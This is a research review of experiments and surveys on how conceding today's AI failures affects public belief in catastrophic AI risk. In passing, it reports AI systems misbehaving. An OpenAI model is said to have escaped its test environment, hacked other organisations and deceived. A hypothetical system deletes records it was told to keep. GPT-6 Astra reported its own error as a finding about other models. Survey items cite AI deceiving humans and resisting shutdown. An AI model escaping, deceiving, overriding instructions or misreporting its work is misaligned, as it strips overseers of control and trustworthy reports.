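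*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment in a different setting where researchers randomly varied statements about AI's mistakes. Some visitors to a website saw cards about the risks of asking a chatbot for health information, and some groups also saw cards explaining the mechanisms behind those risks. The experiment was about trust and confidence in decisions. Someone who learns not to rely on a chatbot for medical advice may not change their mind about whether future AI could escape human control.

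Cost can hardly explain why nobody has run the direct test. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments on AI messages. At that rate, recruiting 1,800 people, 600 for each of the three versions of the short AI warning, would cost about $15,000. That would be about enough people to detect the small average advantage O'Keefe found for concessions with a reply.

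### Counterarguments under an AI warning

The closest study is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal series of four polls from 2024. The polls included about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

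The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, without replies to them. To the pollsters' surprise, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. The pollsters removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth polls, and estimates rose overall.

| Second estimate compared with the first | With counterarguments (40 people) | Main poll, without counterarguments (about 500 people) |
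|---|---|---|
| Lower | 21 people (52%) | 15% |
| Higher | 7 people (18%) | 20% |
| Same | 12 people (30%) | 65% |

The share of people who became more worried was almost the same in both columns. If the counterarguments caused the difference, they did so mainly by reducing worry among people whose worry would otherwise not have changed.

That would fit the research on other topics, in which unanswered concessions made messages slightly less persuasive. But the gap here is far larger than the effects found in that research, which is a reason to suspect that something else contributed to it.

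The split among the 40 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 tries.

A more serious problem is that the pollsters didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. They changed the survey from one poll to the next, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, 70% of the people who saw counterarguments changed their estimates, compared with 35% in the main poll. AI Impacts found that estimates moved much more in both directions when people answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Imprecise answers alone shouldn't make three times as many people lower their estimates as raise them, but they make a group of 40 even less informative.

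It is also unclear what the polls measured. One of the 11 arguments was a control that consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The pollsters introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It did better than two of the ten real arguments at raising estimates of catastrophe, and people rated it more compelling than eight of them.

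A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that the control is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, so people may have called it compelling without thinking it showed any danger. If so, the ratings measured something closer to message credibility than to risk belief. This could also explain why people who saw counterarguments often called the main argument fairly compelling and then lowered their risk estimates. Some answers are still hard to interpret. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

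The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who warn about AI often rely on it. Commenters noticed that it gave 5% as an example of the "substantial" probability that experts put on human extinction. The median first estimate in these polls was 11%, and someone who started at 20% could reasonably conclude that the experts were less worried than he was. A speaker can therefore accidentally make a concession by citing a figure that alarms her but reassures her audience.

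The polls don't test a concession, because a list of counterarguments can look like someone else's rebuttal, whereas a speaker who admits that AI fails at long projects is choosing to grant a point herself. One commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, hoping to cancel the effect of mentioning it. A poll testing this would be useful, especially if it randomly assigned people to see no counterarguments, unanswered ones or answered ones.

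### One sentence about danger and one about progress

A much larger experiment did use random assignment, though its texts were very short. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read that some people say AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A second group read that some people say it can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third group read both sentences in random order, and a fourth read neither.

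The researchers asked whether people supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more support for AI.

| Text after the definition | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Danger | 490 | 2.41 |
| Progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

Only the difference between the danger and progress groups was statistically significant, and it was small (d = 0.17). In the most relevant comparison, between people who read only about danger and people who read both sentences, scores differed by 0.14. Bingaman and colleagues did not find this difference significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.25 without that correction. The good news may therefore have cancelled most of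 the warning's effect, but the evidence is weak.

Even a clear result from this experiment would not show what happens when a speaker admits AI's failures. The good news it presented was that AI is useful, not that it is weak. A reader could accept both this and the warning, and conclude that AI is powerful enough to cure diseases and to end humanity. Both sentences also reported what "some say", so neither was a concession by a particular speaker. The questions were about support for AI, which can fall because of worries about jobs or privacy as well as fear of extinction.

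One sentence may also be too little to change many minds. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a whole article on AI's benefits, a whole article on its risks, or only a definition of AI. Compared with the definition, the article on risks lowered support for AI development by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.24 points. Nobody read about both, so the experiment could not show how much a longer passage on benefits would weaken a longer warning.

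People who promote AI also make concessions. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, tested one alongside other arguments for AI in a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults. This "reassurance" argument acknowledged AI's risks and then outlined how to address them. It did not measurably change opinion. The only argument that did was about better public services, such as shorter waiting times in the National Health Service. That argument raised support for AI from 45% to 56%.

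This doesn't show that the concession failed, because Teneo compared the reassurance argument with arguments on other subjects, not with the same argument without the admission of risk. Perhaps people cared more about seeing a doctor sooner than about hearing that someone was managing the risks.

### The more frightening article was less credible

A third study used longer texts and asked about risk directly. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

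People then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised their ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. People who read the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to give existential risk the lowest rating, and 9% gave it the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

However, readers found the fear article less credible. Roniger's analysis suggests that this weakened the article's effect, but that the fear it aroused more than compensated. These readers responded in the opposite way to the man who trusts a speaker more after a concession but worries less about AI.

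All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences among them were not statistically significant, so readers who were less alarmed did not necessarily want less regulation. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, perhaps partly because they found it more credible and expected regulation to work better. The fear article increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause on some AI development. Someone campaigning for an agency might therefore lose no support by including good news, but someone campaigning for a pause might lose some.

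The comparison between the fear and mixed articles is this experiment's closest test of adding a concession. But the concession in the mixed article was that people were making progress on safety, not that AI was failing. Both are reasons to worry less, but a reader who hears that safety research is going well may expect the danger to keep shrinking, while one who hears that AI is still bad at long projects may expect the danger to grow as the systems improve.

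The mixed article also ended with its reassuring material, and the AI Impacts polls listed counterarguments beneath some of their arguments. Neither study included a warning that gave the reassuring material first and then explained why the danger remained, which is the order used in the version of the short AI warning with a reply.

Random assignment supports the conclusion that the articles had different effects, but not that fear or credibility caused the difference. Roniger measured people's emotions and opinion of the article after they read it, so people who already worried about AI may have been both more frightened by it and more inclined to rate the risk as high. She used only one article of each kind, and told a reader that although she had written them herself to keep them comparable, they certainly differed in more than emotion. She also says that she tested too many things without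 firm hypotheses, and asks people to treat the results with caution.

### Admitting that it sounds like science fiction

Many people think of a film when they hear a warning about runaway AI, and one group of researchers has included an acknowledgement of this in a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with American liberals and conservatives, with men and women in separate groups. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment.

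The first round, in late July, used a script arguing that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The conservatives' reaction fits the polls in which few Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies, but those polls don't explain why liberals were more receptive.

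Engagious rewrote the script before the second round in August, dropping the three company leaders and adding the story of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations' systems and engaged in deception. The new script also acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" nature of AI risk.

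The second script worked much better. In July, some people dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. In August, people took them more seriously, and many were horrified by the incident, which most had not heard of.

The admission may have helped, but the focus groups can't show that it did, because the second script changed other things too. It added a real incident, left out company leaders and replaced one argument about present harms. The July argument, that AI is making people dumber, fell flat because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The August argument, that AI is dehumanising, scored better. Engagious also reports no control group and did not randomly assign people to a script.

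Engagious gives most of the credit to the incident. It thinks the mention of science fiction gave people a familiar reference point, which may be why they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Someone who mentions *Terminator* may be taking the warning seriously or making fun of it, so these references don't show whether the admission made the speaker more credible.

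Other research supports the idea that the story caused much of the effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but those about identifiable victims increased it more than those that relied on statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. An account of one model breaking out and hacking into other systems is also much more vivid than a list of worried executives.

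It is less clear how much dropping the executives helped. Brodeur found that messages about AI and the environment had much the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. But neither messenger has a product to sell, so the result may not apply to the head of an AI company.

Admitting that a warning sounds like science fiction is probably fairly safe, because listeners have already noticed the resemblance, and it is almost no evidence of how likely the danger is. At most, the admission might remind a sceptic that people could have got the idea from films. The August script also had a strong reply to the admission, because the incident had really happened.

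Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more worried about film references. They argue that audiences used to killer robots and heroic rescues may come to see an AI takeover as fiction, like superhero villains, and not as a subject for serious debate. Mentioning Hollywood could strengthen that association.

The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues gives some evidence against this. They also randomly assigned people to see either no pictures or pictures of ordinary voice assistants, real robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no reliable effect on their own. But of the 16 combinations of text and pictures, support for AI was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who read the sentence about danger and saw Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, and Ultron, from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. The film villains at least did not make people dismiss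 the warning. This may not apply to a speaker who says "I know this sounds like a film", because that speaker is trying to look reasonable, whereas a picture of a killer robot may simply frighten people.

Four scripts would be enough to separate the effects of the two main changes Engagious made: one with both the incident and the admission, one with only the incident, one with only the admission, and one with neither.

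### Objections discussed on stage

In March 2026 an audience at Harvard University heard a warning about AI along with objections to it, and most of those who changed their minds became more worried. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

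Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. Soares discussed these points with him, so the format was closer to an answered concession than to a list of unanswered counterarguments.

Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not move. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

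| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Among people who changed their estimates, 83% of those at the Harvard talk became more worried, compared with 25% of those who saw the unanswered counterarguments in the AI Impacts polls. Replying to counterarguments may explain this difference, but the two audiences also differed in most other ways. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and spent an hour with its author, while the people in the polls read a short argument on a screen.

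The Harvard survey had no group that heard the talk without the objections, so it cannot show whether discussing them helped. Soares might have alarmed people more if he had spoken alone for the whole hour. The survey also had no comparison group of people who didn't attend, and some attendees may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If the least convinced people were the most likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results exaggerate how persuasive the event was.

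The figures for self-described experts depend on two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, such as the one about language models. The experts may also have heard Soares's case many times before and had little left to learn from it.

This event is modestly encouraging for someone preparing a public talk. The audience as a whole became more worried despite objections from a well-informed questioner, and none of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject became less worried. But the objections in the published example were about whether AI would share human goals, and a discussion of why AI still makes elementary mistakes might have gone differently.

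### How much a one-sided warning can do

Knowing how large a warning's effect is without a concession makes it easier to judge what a concession changes. Two studies give very different impressions of the size of that effect, mainly because they measured different things.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI's risks to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. The 18 messages were divided equally among six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

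Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups of the public, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of test forces people to choose among messages, so it ranks them without showing whether any of them works. Even the message in last place might persuade many people. People can also believe that AI might destroy humanity but be more moved to sign a petition about their job. With only three messages per theme, a single awkward sentence can shift the theme's average. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

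The contrast with Teneo's survey shows how much the results depend on the question. Early in 2026, Teneo asked British adults to choose the most important drawback of AI from a list of six. The most common choice, at 24%, was that AI might do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways nobody can predict. That is close to existential risk but doesn't mention extinction, and people were saying what worried them rather than what would make them act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a trial with 3,467 British adults that also measured willingness to act on different AI harms.

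These surveys can help a speaker choose which danger to talk about, but not whether to include a concession. A speaker who warned about job losses instead of extinction would still face the same problem, since a system that can't finish a long project also can't replace the people who do such projects for a living.

The other study measured people's views before and after they read a one-sided warning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", affects how people see it. Between January and May 2026, they gave 815 Americans packets of articles to read. Four of the five packets explained AI neutrally, with or without such language, and the wording made little or no difference to people's views.

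The fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers included it to check that reading could change people's views at all within one session. After reading it, the 97 people in the analysis viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe.

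Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which here compare how well the data fit a real change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The result about society is also more secure because the researchers repeated that question word for word after the reading, but changed the questions about testing. People may have seemed less confident about testing partly because the second set of questions invited more doubtful answers.

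The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. These questions changed between the two surveys, which makes a shift harder to interpret. With 97 people, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Hou and colleagues reported how views changed within the Doomsday group but did not report how that compared with the changes among people who read the neutral packets, so some of the change could have come from spending half an hour thinking about AI.

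The packet of three alarming articles made people more pessimistic about AI in general but didn't clearly change their beliefs about loss of control, the danger that matters most to many people who warn about AI. If three articles can't reliably change that belief in a group of 97, a group that size is too small to detect the effect of adding one sentence about AI's failures. An experiment on concessions would need many more readers. It would also need to ask about loss of control directly, because a question about AI's overall effect on society could pick up a change in mood but miss a change in beliefs about risk.

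## Do AI's present failures make people less worried about future AI?

Admitting that an AI system failed can make listeners less worried about future AI if they think it failed because it is weak, or more worried if they think it failed because its makers can't control it. No published experiment appears to have compared these reactions directly. In surveys, some people who reject warnings about AI give its present weakness as a reason, but many people know AI makes mistakes and still consider it risky.

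### Two conclusions from one failure

The same AI failure can reassure one person and worry another. Suppose a town gives an AI system three weeks to redesign its bus timetable. By the second week the system has lost track of its earlier decisions, and the timetable it delivers leaves out some buses' return trips to the depot. One resident concludes that AI won't take over the world if it can't schedule buses. Another notices that the system reported the job as finished and that nobody caught the error until the drivers did. She wonders what would happen if the town let a more powerful system run its water supply.

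Suppose the town tells the system not to delete any passenger records, and it deletes them anyway to free up storage. The first resident may again think the system is just stupid. But the second has a better argument this time, because leaving the records alone required no skill. A more capable system that ignored instructions in the same way could do much more damage.

The first resident assumes either that later systems will have the same weakness or that people will have time to prepare once it disappears. The second assumes that developers won't get better at controlling AI as it becomes more capable. She could be wrong if the system deleted the records because it misread the instruction, since a system that reads better might obey. But better reading won't help if the system understood the instruction and deleted the records anyway.

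How a failure affects a warning therefore depends on whether greater ability would fix it. If it would, as with the timetable, the failure is a sign of weakness, and mentioning it in a warning is a concession. If the failure would remain while the system gained more power to do harm, it supports the warning. In the earlier calculation of how a careful listener should react, the botched timetable would have a likelihood ratio below 1, and the deliberate deletion a ratio above 1.

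A listener can also accept part of each resident's view and conclude that AI is too weak to be very dangerous this year but could be very dangerous later. A warning that concedes a point and then replies to it is meant to produce that belief.

### Why some people rejected a warning about extinction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans that year whether they agreed, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. These were the main reasons, and one person could give several:

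| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

If a speaker says that today's AI systems fail at long projects and doesn't explain why the risk is still pressing, listeners can easily conclude that the danger can wait. Some of the 342 people reached this conclusion from failures they had noticed themselves. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and concluded that catastrophe was not close. Another thought AI would probably never be in a position to cause extinction because it makes things up.

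Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people treated AI's present inability to cause extinction as enough reason not to worry now. These people may have had other reasons they didn't write down, such as believing that AI will improve slowly or that governments could react in time.

These two beliefs call for different replies. A speaker can answer someone who expects slow progress by saying that limits like these have been receding quickly, but that doesn't address the belief that governments will deal with the problem when it arrives. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations have to start well in advance, or why people couldn't solve the problem later. A speaker could make that case without claiming that dangerous AI is close or forecasting when AI will improve. For example, she might say that inspectors need years of training, so a government that waits for a dangerous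 system before hiring them will hire them too late.

The 5% who said AI was "not capable" tended to say that it lacks emotions, consciousness or independence. Most of their comments weren't about its failures. Telling them that AI can't finish a long project would give them a new reason for a view they already held.

The percentages are a poor guide to how many people think this way. The 21.6% who said "not yet" were about 74 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed, and the sample was not weighted to match the US population. The statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so people could reject the comparison while still wanting action on AI. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons, and may keep objecting after their stated objection is answered. The survey did not test whether mentioning a failure changed anyone's view.

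### What people have thought since 2023

No later survey appears to have sorted objections in the same way, but newer surveys have asked about some of the same beliefs. They suggest that people may now be less likely to dismiss the risks on the grounds that AI isn't capable enough yet. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from late September and early October 2025, in which 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years. The survey defined this as AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, including research projects from start to finish without human guidance. AI's present failures should do little to reassure people who expect such AI by 2027.

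The idea that AI will stay under control is still common. In October 2025, 41.5% of the Americans surveyed by Eom and colleagues at least somewhat agreed that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. The much lower figure in the 2023 survey, 8.8%, doesn't show that the belief has since spread, because agreeing with a statement is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and the 2023 figure covered only people who had rejected the extinction warning.

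Some experts also trust in human control of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether "we can always just turn off the AI" if it behaves badly. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about scalable oversight may have made experts less confident in the off switch, or those who already doubted it may have been more likely to study the subject.

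In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Someone could want this guarantee and still believe that such a switch already exists. A speaker may therefore be able to win support for a rule guaranteeing control even among people who find the danger far-fetched.

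Knowing that AI makes mistakes has not made Americans relaxed about AI in general. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found in May 2025 that 70% of 1,503 Americans thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. In the October survey, 74% knew that a definitive answer from AI might be wrong, and 49% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. At least 23% of respondents must therefore have held both views.

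Some of them may have thought AI risky because it makes mistakes, since relying on an unreliable machine is a problem for society even if people never lose control of it. This kind of worry can rise while fear of a takeover falls. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes an Anthropic survey in which the better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to let it help. Someone who learns that AI is bad at long projects might become less willing to use it at work and less afraid of what it could do on its own.

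### Do people who know more about AI worry more?

The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also tested what people knew about AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette, which carried out the survey, asked which of 16 things AI can already do. People who got more answers right tended to be more worried and more supportive of strict regulation:

| View | High score (24% of people) | Moderate score (61%) | Low score (15%) |
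|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI should wait for proof of safety, or never be developed | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

People who know more about what AI can and can't do are more worried, but this doesn't show that conceding AI's limits would worry people more. The score doesn't separate knowledge of AI's limits from knowledge of its powers. People earned points for knowing that AI can't feel emotions or run a successful company, and also for knowing that it can deceive humans and take actions to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer still knew that it can resist shutdown. If knowledge made the high scorers worry, these two facts seem a more likely cause than AI's limits.

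Other differences between the groups could explain the pattern too. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and 53% had been to college, compared with 22% of the low scorers. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about curing diseases, so they may simply have had weaker opinions about AI or taken less care over the survey. People who were already worried may also have read more about AI and scored better as a result.

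The relationship reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Bryson Gillette found that 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development of AI, compared with 39% of people with low scores on the test. Support was also 39% among daily users of AI, who have presumably seen plenty of failures but may also have jobs or habits that make them like AI.

Comparing answers to single questions would be more useful. If people who knew that AI can't run a company were less worried than otherwise similar people who thought it could, that would suggest that knowing about this limitation reassures people. But knowledge built up over years may affect people differently from one sentence in a warning. Measuring the sentence's effect would require an experiment that randomly assigns some people to read it.

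### An experiment on how independent AI seems

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such an experiment, but it varied how independent an AI system was. Its American participants read about Corion, an invented AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the first experiment, 129 people read that Corion could turn itself on at any time, act independently and change its own goals. Another 125 read that it could do none of this. Everyone then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations.

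People who read about the independent Corion thought AI was more harmful (d = 0.28). The effect appeared again in two larger experiments, though their results imply smaller sizes of about d = 0.24 and d = 0.11. Corion's independence did not affect support for bans on advanced AI in any of the three experiments.

These effects are small considering how strongly the texts differed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the first experiment rated the independent Corion's autonomy at 75 and the other Corion's at 12. This 63-point gap changed their view of AI's harmfulness by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. If a sentence about failed projects made AI seem 10 points less autonomous, a proportional effect would lower perceived harm by less than a tenth of a point. A concession could also reassure people in other ways, such as by making AI seem less intelligent, so its total effect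 might be larger.

Pauketat and colleagues also could not tell which description of Corion made the difference. Each participant read either that it was very independent or that it was not independent at all, so the first description may have alarmed people or the second may have reassured them. A machine that waits for orders also has not failed at anything. It may seem safe because it is obedient, but one that botches a timetable may seem weak without seeming obedient.

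They also tested whether describing Corion as able to feel changed how harmful people thought AI was. In one experiment, people who read that Corion had senses and emotions thought AI was more harmful than did people who read that it had neither (d = 0.32). In the two later experiments, which described Corion's independence and feelings separately, its feelings made no reliable difference to perceived harm. People in the earlier experiment may have assumed that a machine with feelings would also act on its own. If so, a speaker who concedes that AI has no feelings may reassure only listeners who take this to mean that it can't act on its own.

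### Admitting a limitation and citing a present harm

People who warn about AI often mention its failures to show that it is already hurting people. Such present harms are different from limitations, which are things the system can't do. One way to tell them apart is to ask which side of a debate would mention them. Someone who thinks AI is harmless might well mention that it loses track of long projects, but probably not that a patient took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice.

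Citing the patient therefore supports the warning and concedes nothing. It may be a good argument, but the speaker can't expect it to make her seem fairer, because an alarmist would use it too. The same mistake can also be presented as either a concession or a warning. "AI still invents court cases" admits a weakness, while "a woman lost her case because her lawyer trusted an AI" describes a harm. A speaker who says only the second has told her audience nothing reassuring.

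Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, also distinguish failures from the harms they might cause. In August 2025 they asked 960 Americans to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Some people read only what they were using it for, and others also read what went wrong. Of the first group's suggestions about what might go wrong, 27% mentioned invented information and 28% mentioned poor-quality output. People seldom mentioned failures that begin with the developers, such as collecting data improperly or not being open about what a system can't do.

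Both groups then named a possible consequence. In one scenario, Waso says that no African country begins with K, overlooking Kenya, and people worried that this would spread false beliefs. In another, Waso puts a cereal containing nuts in a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and people worried about injury. Li and colleagues classify both mistakes as failures of common sense, but people imagined very different harms. Within each scenario, people tended to name similar harms whether or not they had read about the failure.

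This suggests that people judge the harm mainly by what the AI is being used for. If a speaker says only that "AI invents facts", listeners have to imagine the setting themselves, and someone who uses chatbots to write pub quizzes may imagine a harmless one. If she says that AI invents facts when doctors ask about drug doses, she describes a setting where the failure is dangerous, though this failure is still little evidence that AI will escape human control.

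The survey is a limited guide to what people believe about AI risk because Li and colleagues did not measure whether reading about a failure made people more or less afraid of AI in general. They also asked everyone to think of a consequence, which may have drawn attention to harms that people would otherwise have ignored. The scenarios were about chatbots and ordinary tasks, not future systems, and 93% of participants already used generative AI.

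### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or treating people unfairly. If so, when a speaker discusses both, each might weaken the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

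Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, their ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18.

The second experiment's results were less clear. People who saw the headlines about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but rated their likelihood 0.36 points higher. Neither result was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, although the first came very close. Neither reappeared in the larger third experiment. Overall, the experiments give a speaker little reason to fear that warning about future AI will make her audience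 indifferent to present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't show that mentioning present harms makes a warning about catastrophe more convincing. They concentrate on how headlines about catastrophe affected concern about present harms. Participants in the third experiment did think AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought those harms more probable. A speaker who begins with present harms, as the scripts in the American focus groups did, therefore starts from something her audience already believes. But a listener could agree that biased hiring software is a serious problem without becoming more worried about extinction.

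### Which limitations are likely to reassure people

Some limitations should reassure people more than others, but most of the predictions in this table are inferences. Each assumes that the speaker mentions the limitation without responding to it.

| What the speaker says about today's AI | Likely effect on risk belief | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It fails at long projects | Lower | Inference from people who said "not yet" |
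| It fails at tasks that people find easy | Lower | Inference from experiments on perceived accuracy |
| It can't act without human orders | Slightly lower | Experiments with an invented AI assistant |
| It has no feelings | Little or none | Mixed results from the same experiments |
| It sometimes makes mistakes | Little | Inference, since most people already know |
| It understands instructions but sometimes disobeys them | Higher | Inference, untested |
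| Its developers can't reliably predict what it will do | Higher | Inference, untested |

Failures at easy tasks may be especially reassuring. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI model to be less accurate after it made a mistake on an easy task than after it made one on a hard task. A speaker who says that AI miscounts objects in a picture might therefore make it seem weaker than one who says it can't yet complete a month of scientific research. The first speaker would mislead people unless she added that the same systems can answer expert questions in mathematics.

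Listeners may also have their own reasons to discount AI's failures. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, asked people about different kinds of error. When a chatbot got a fact wrong, about 18% called the error minor, 12% blamed a human (for asking an unclear question, for example), and 10% hoped the AI could learn from it. Someone who expects AI to learn from its mistakes already thinks the weakness is temporary, so hearing it admitted should reassure them less. Someone who blames the user may not count the mistake against AI at all. People took biased answers more seriously, with 19% calling the error major and 15% expressing distrust. They may have seen bias as a sign of a fault in the system rather than an isolated mistake.

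The two limitations at the bottom of the table are evidence for a warning about losing control, so a speaker who mentions only those has not made a concession. But listeners could take "It disobeys instructions" to mean an ordinary malfunction unless she explains that the system understood what it was told. In the 2023 comments, some people were confident that AI would stay under control because it "will only do as programmed". They might take any disobedience for a programming mistake that someone will soon fix. To make the failure worrying, the speaker would have to explain why developers can't simply correct it.

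Many real failures are evidence of both weakness and poor control. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra cut off other models' answers by mistake and then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models. A speaker who mentions only the mistake concedes that AI is still a poor researcher. If she adds that the system reported its own error as a finding, she also gives listeners a reason to worry about relying on a more capable system. Mentioning both is fairer than mentioning only one, but no experiment has tested which part listeners would remember.

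## What happens when critics attack later, or when a forecast fails?

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions minutes after people read a message. People who warn about AI need their listeners to stay convinced after critics reply and some predictions turn out wrong. On other topics, answering an objection in advance helps a belief survive when critics raise it later, though the protection fades within weeks. But an admission about what AI can't do may be out of date within a year.

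### A forecast about the Soviet bomb

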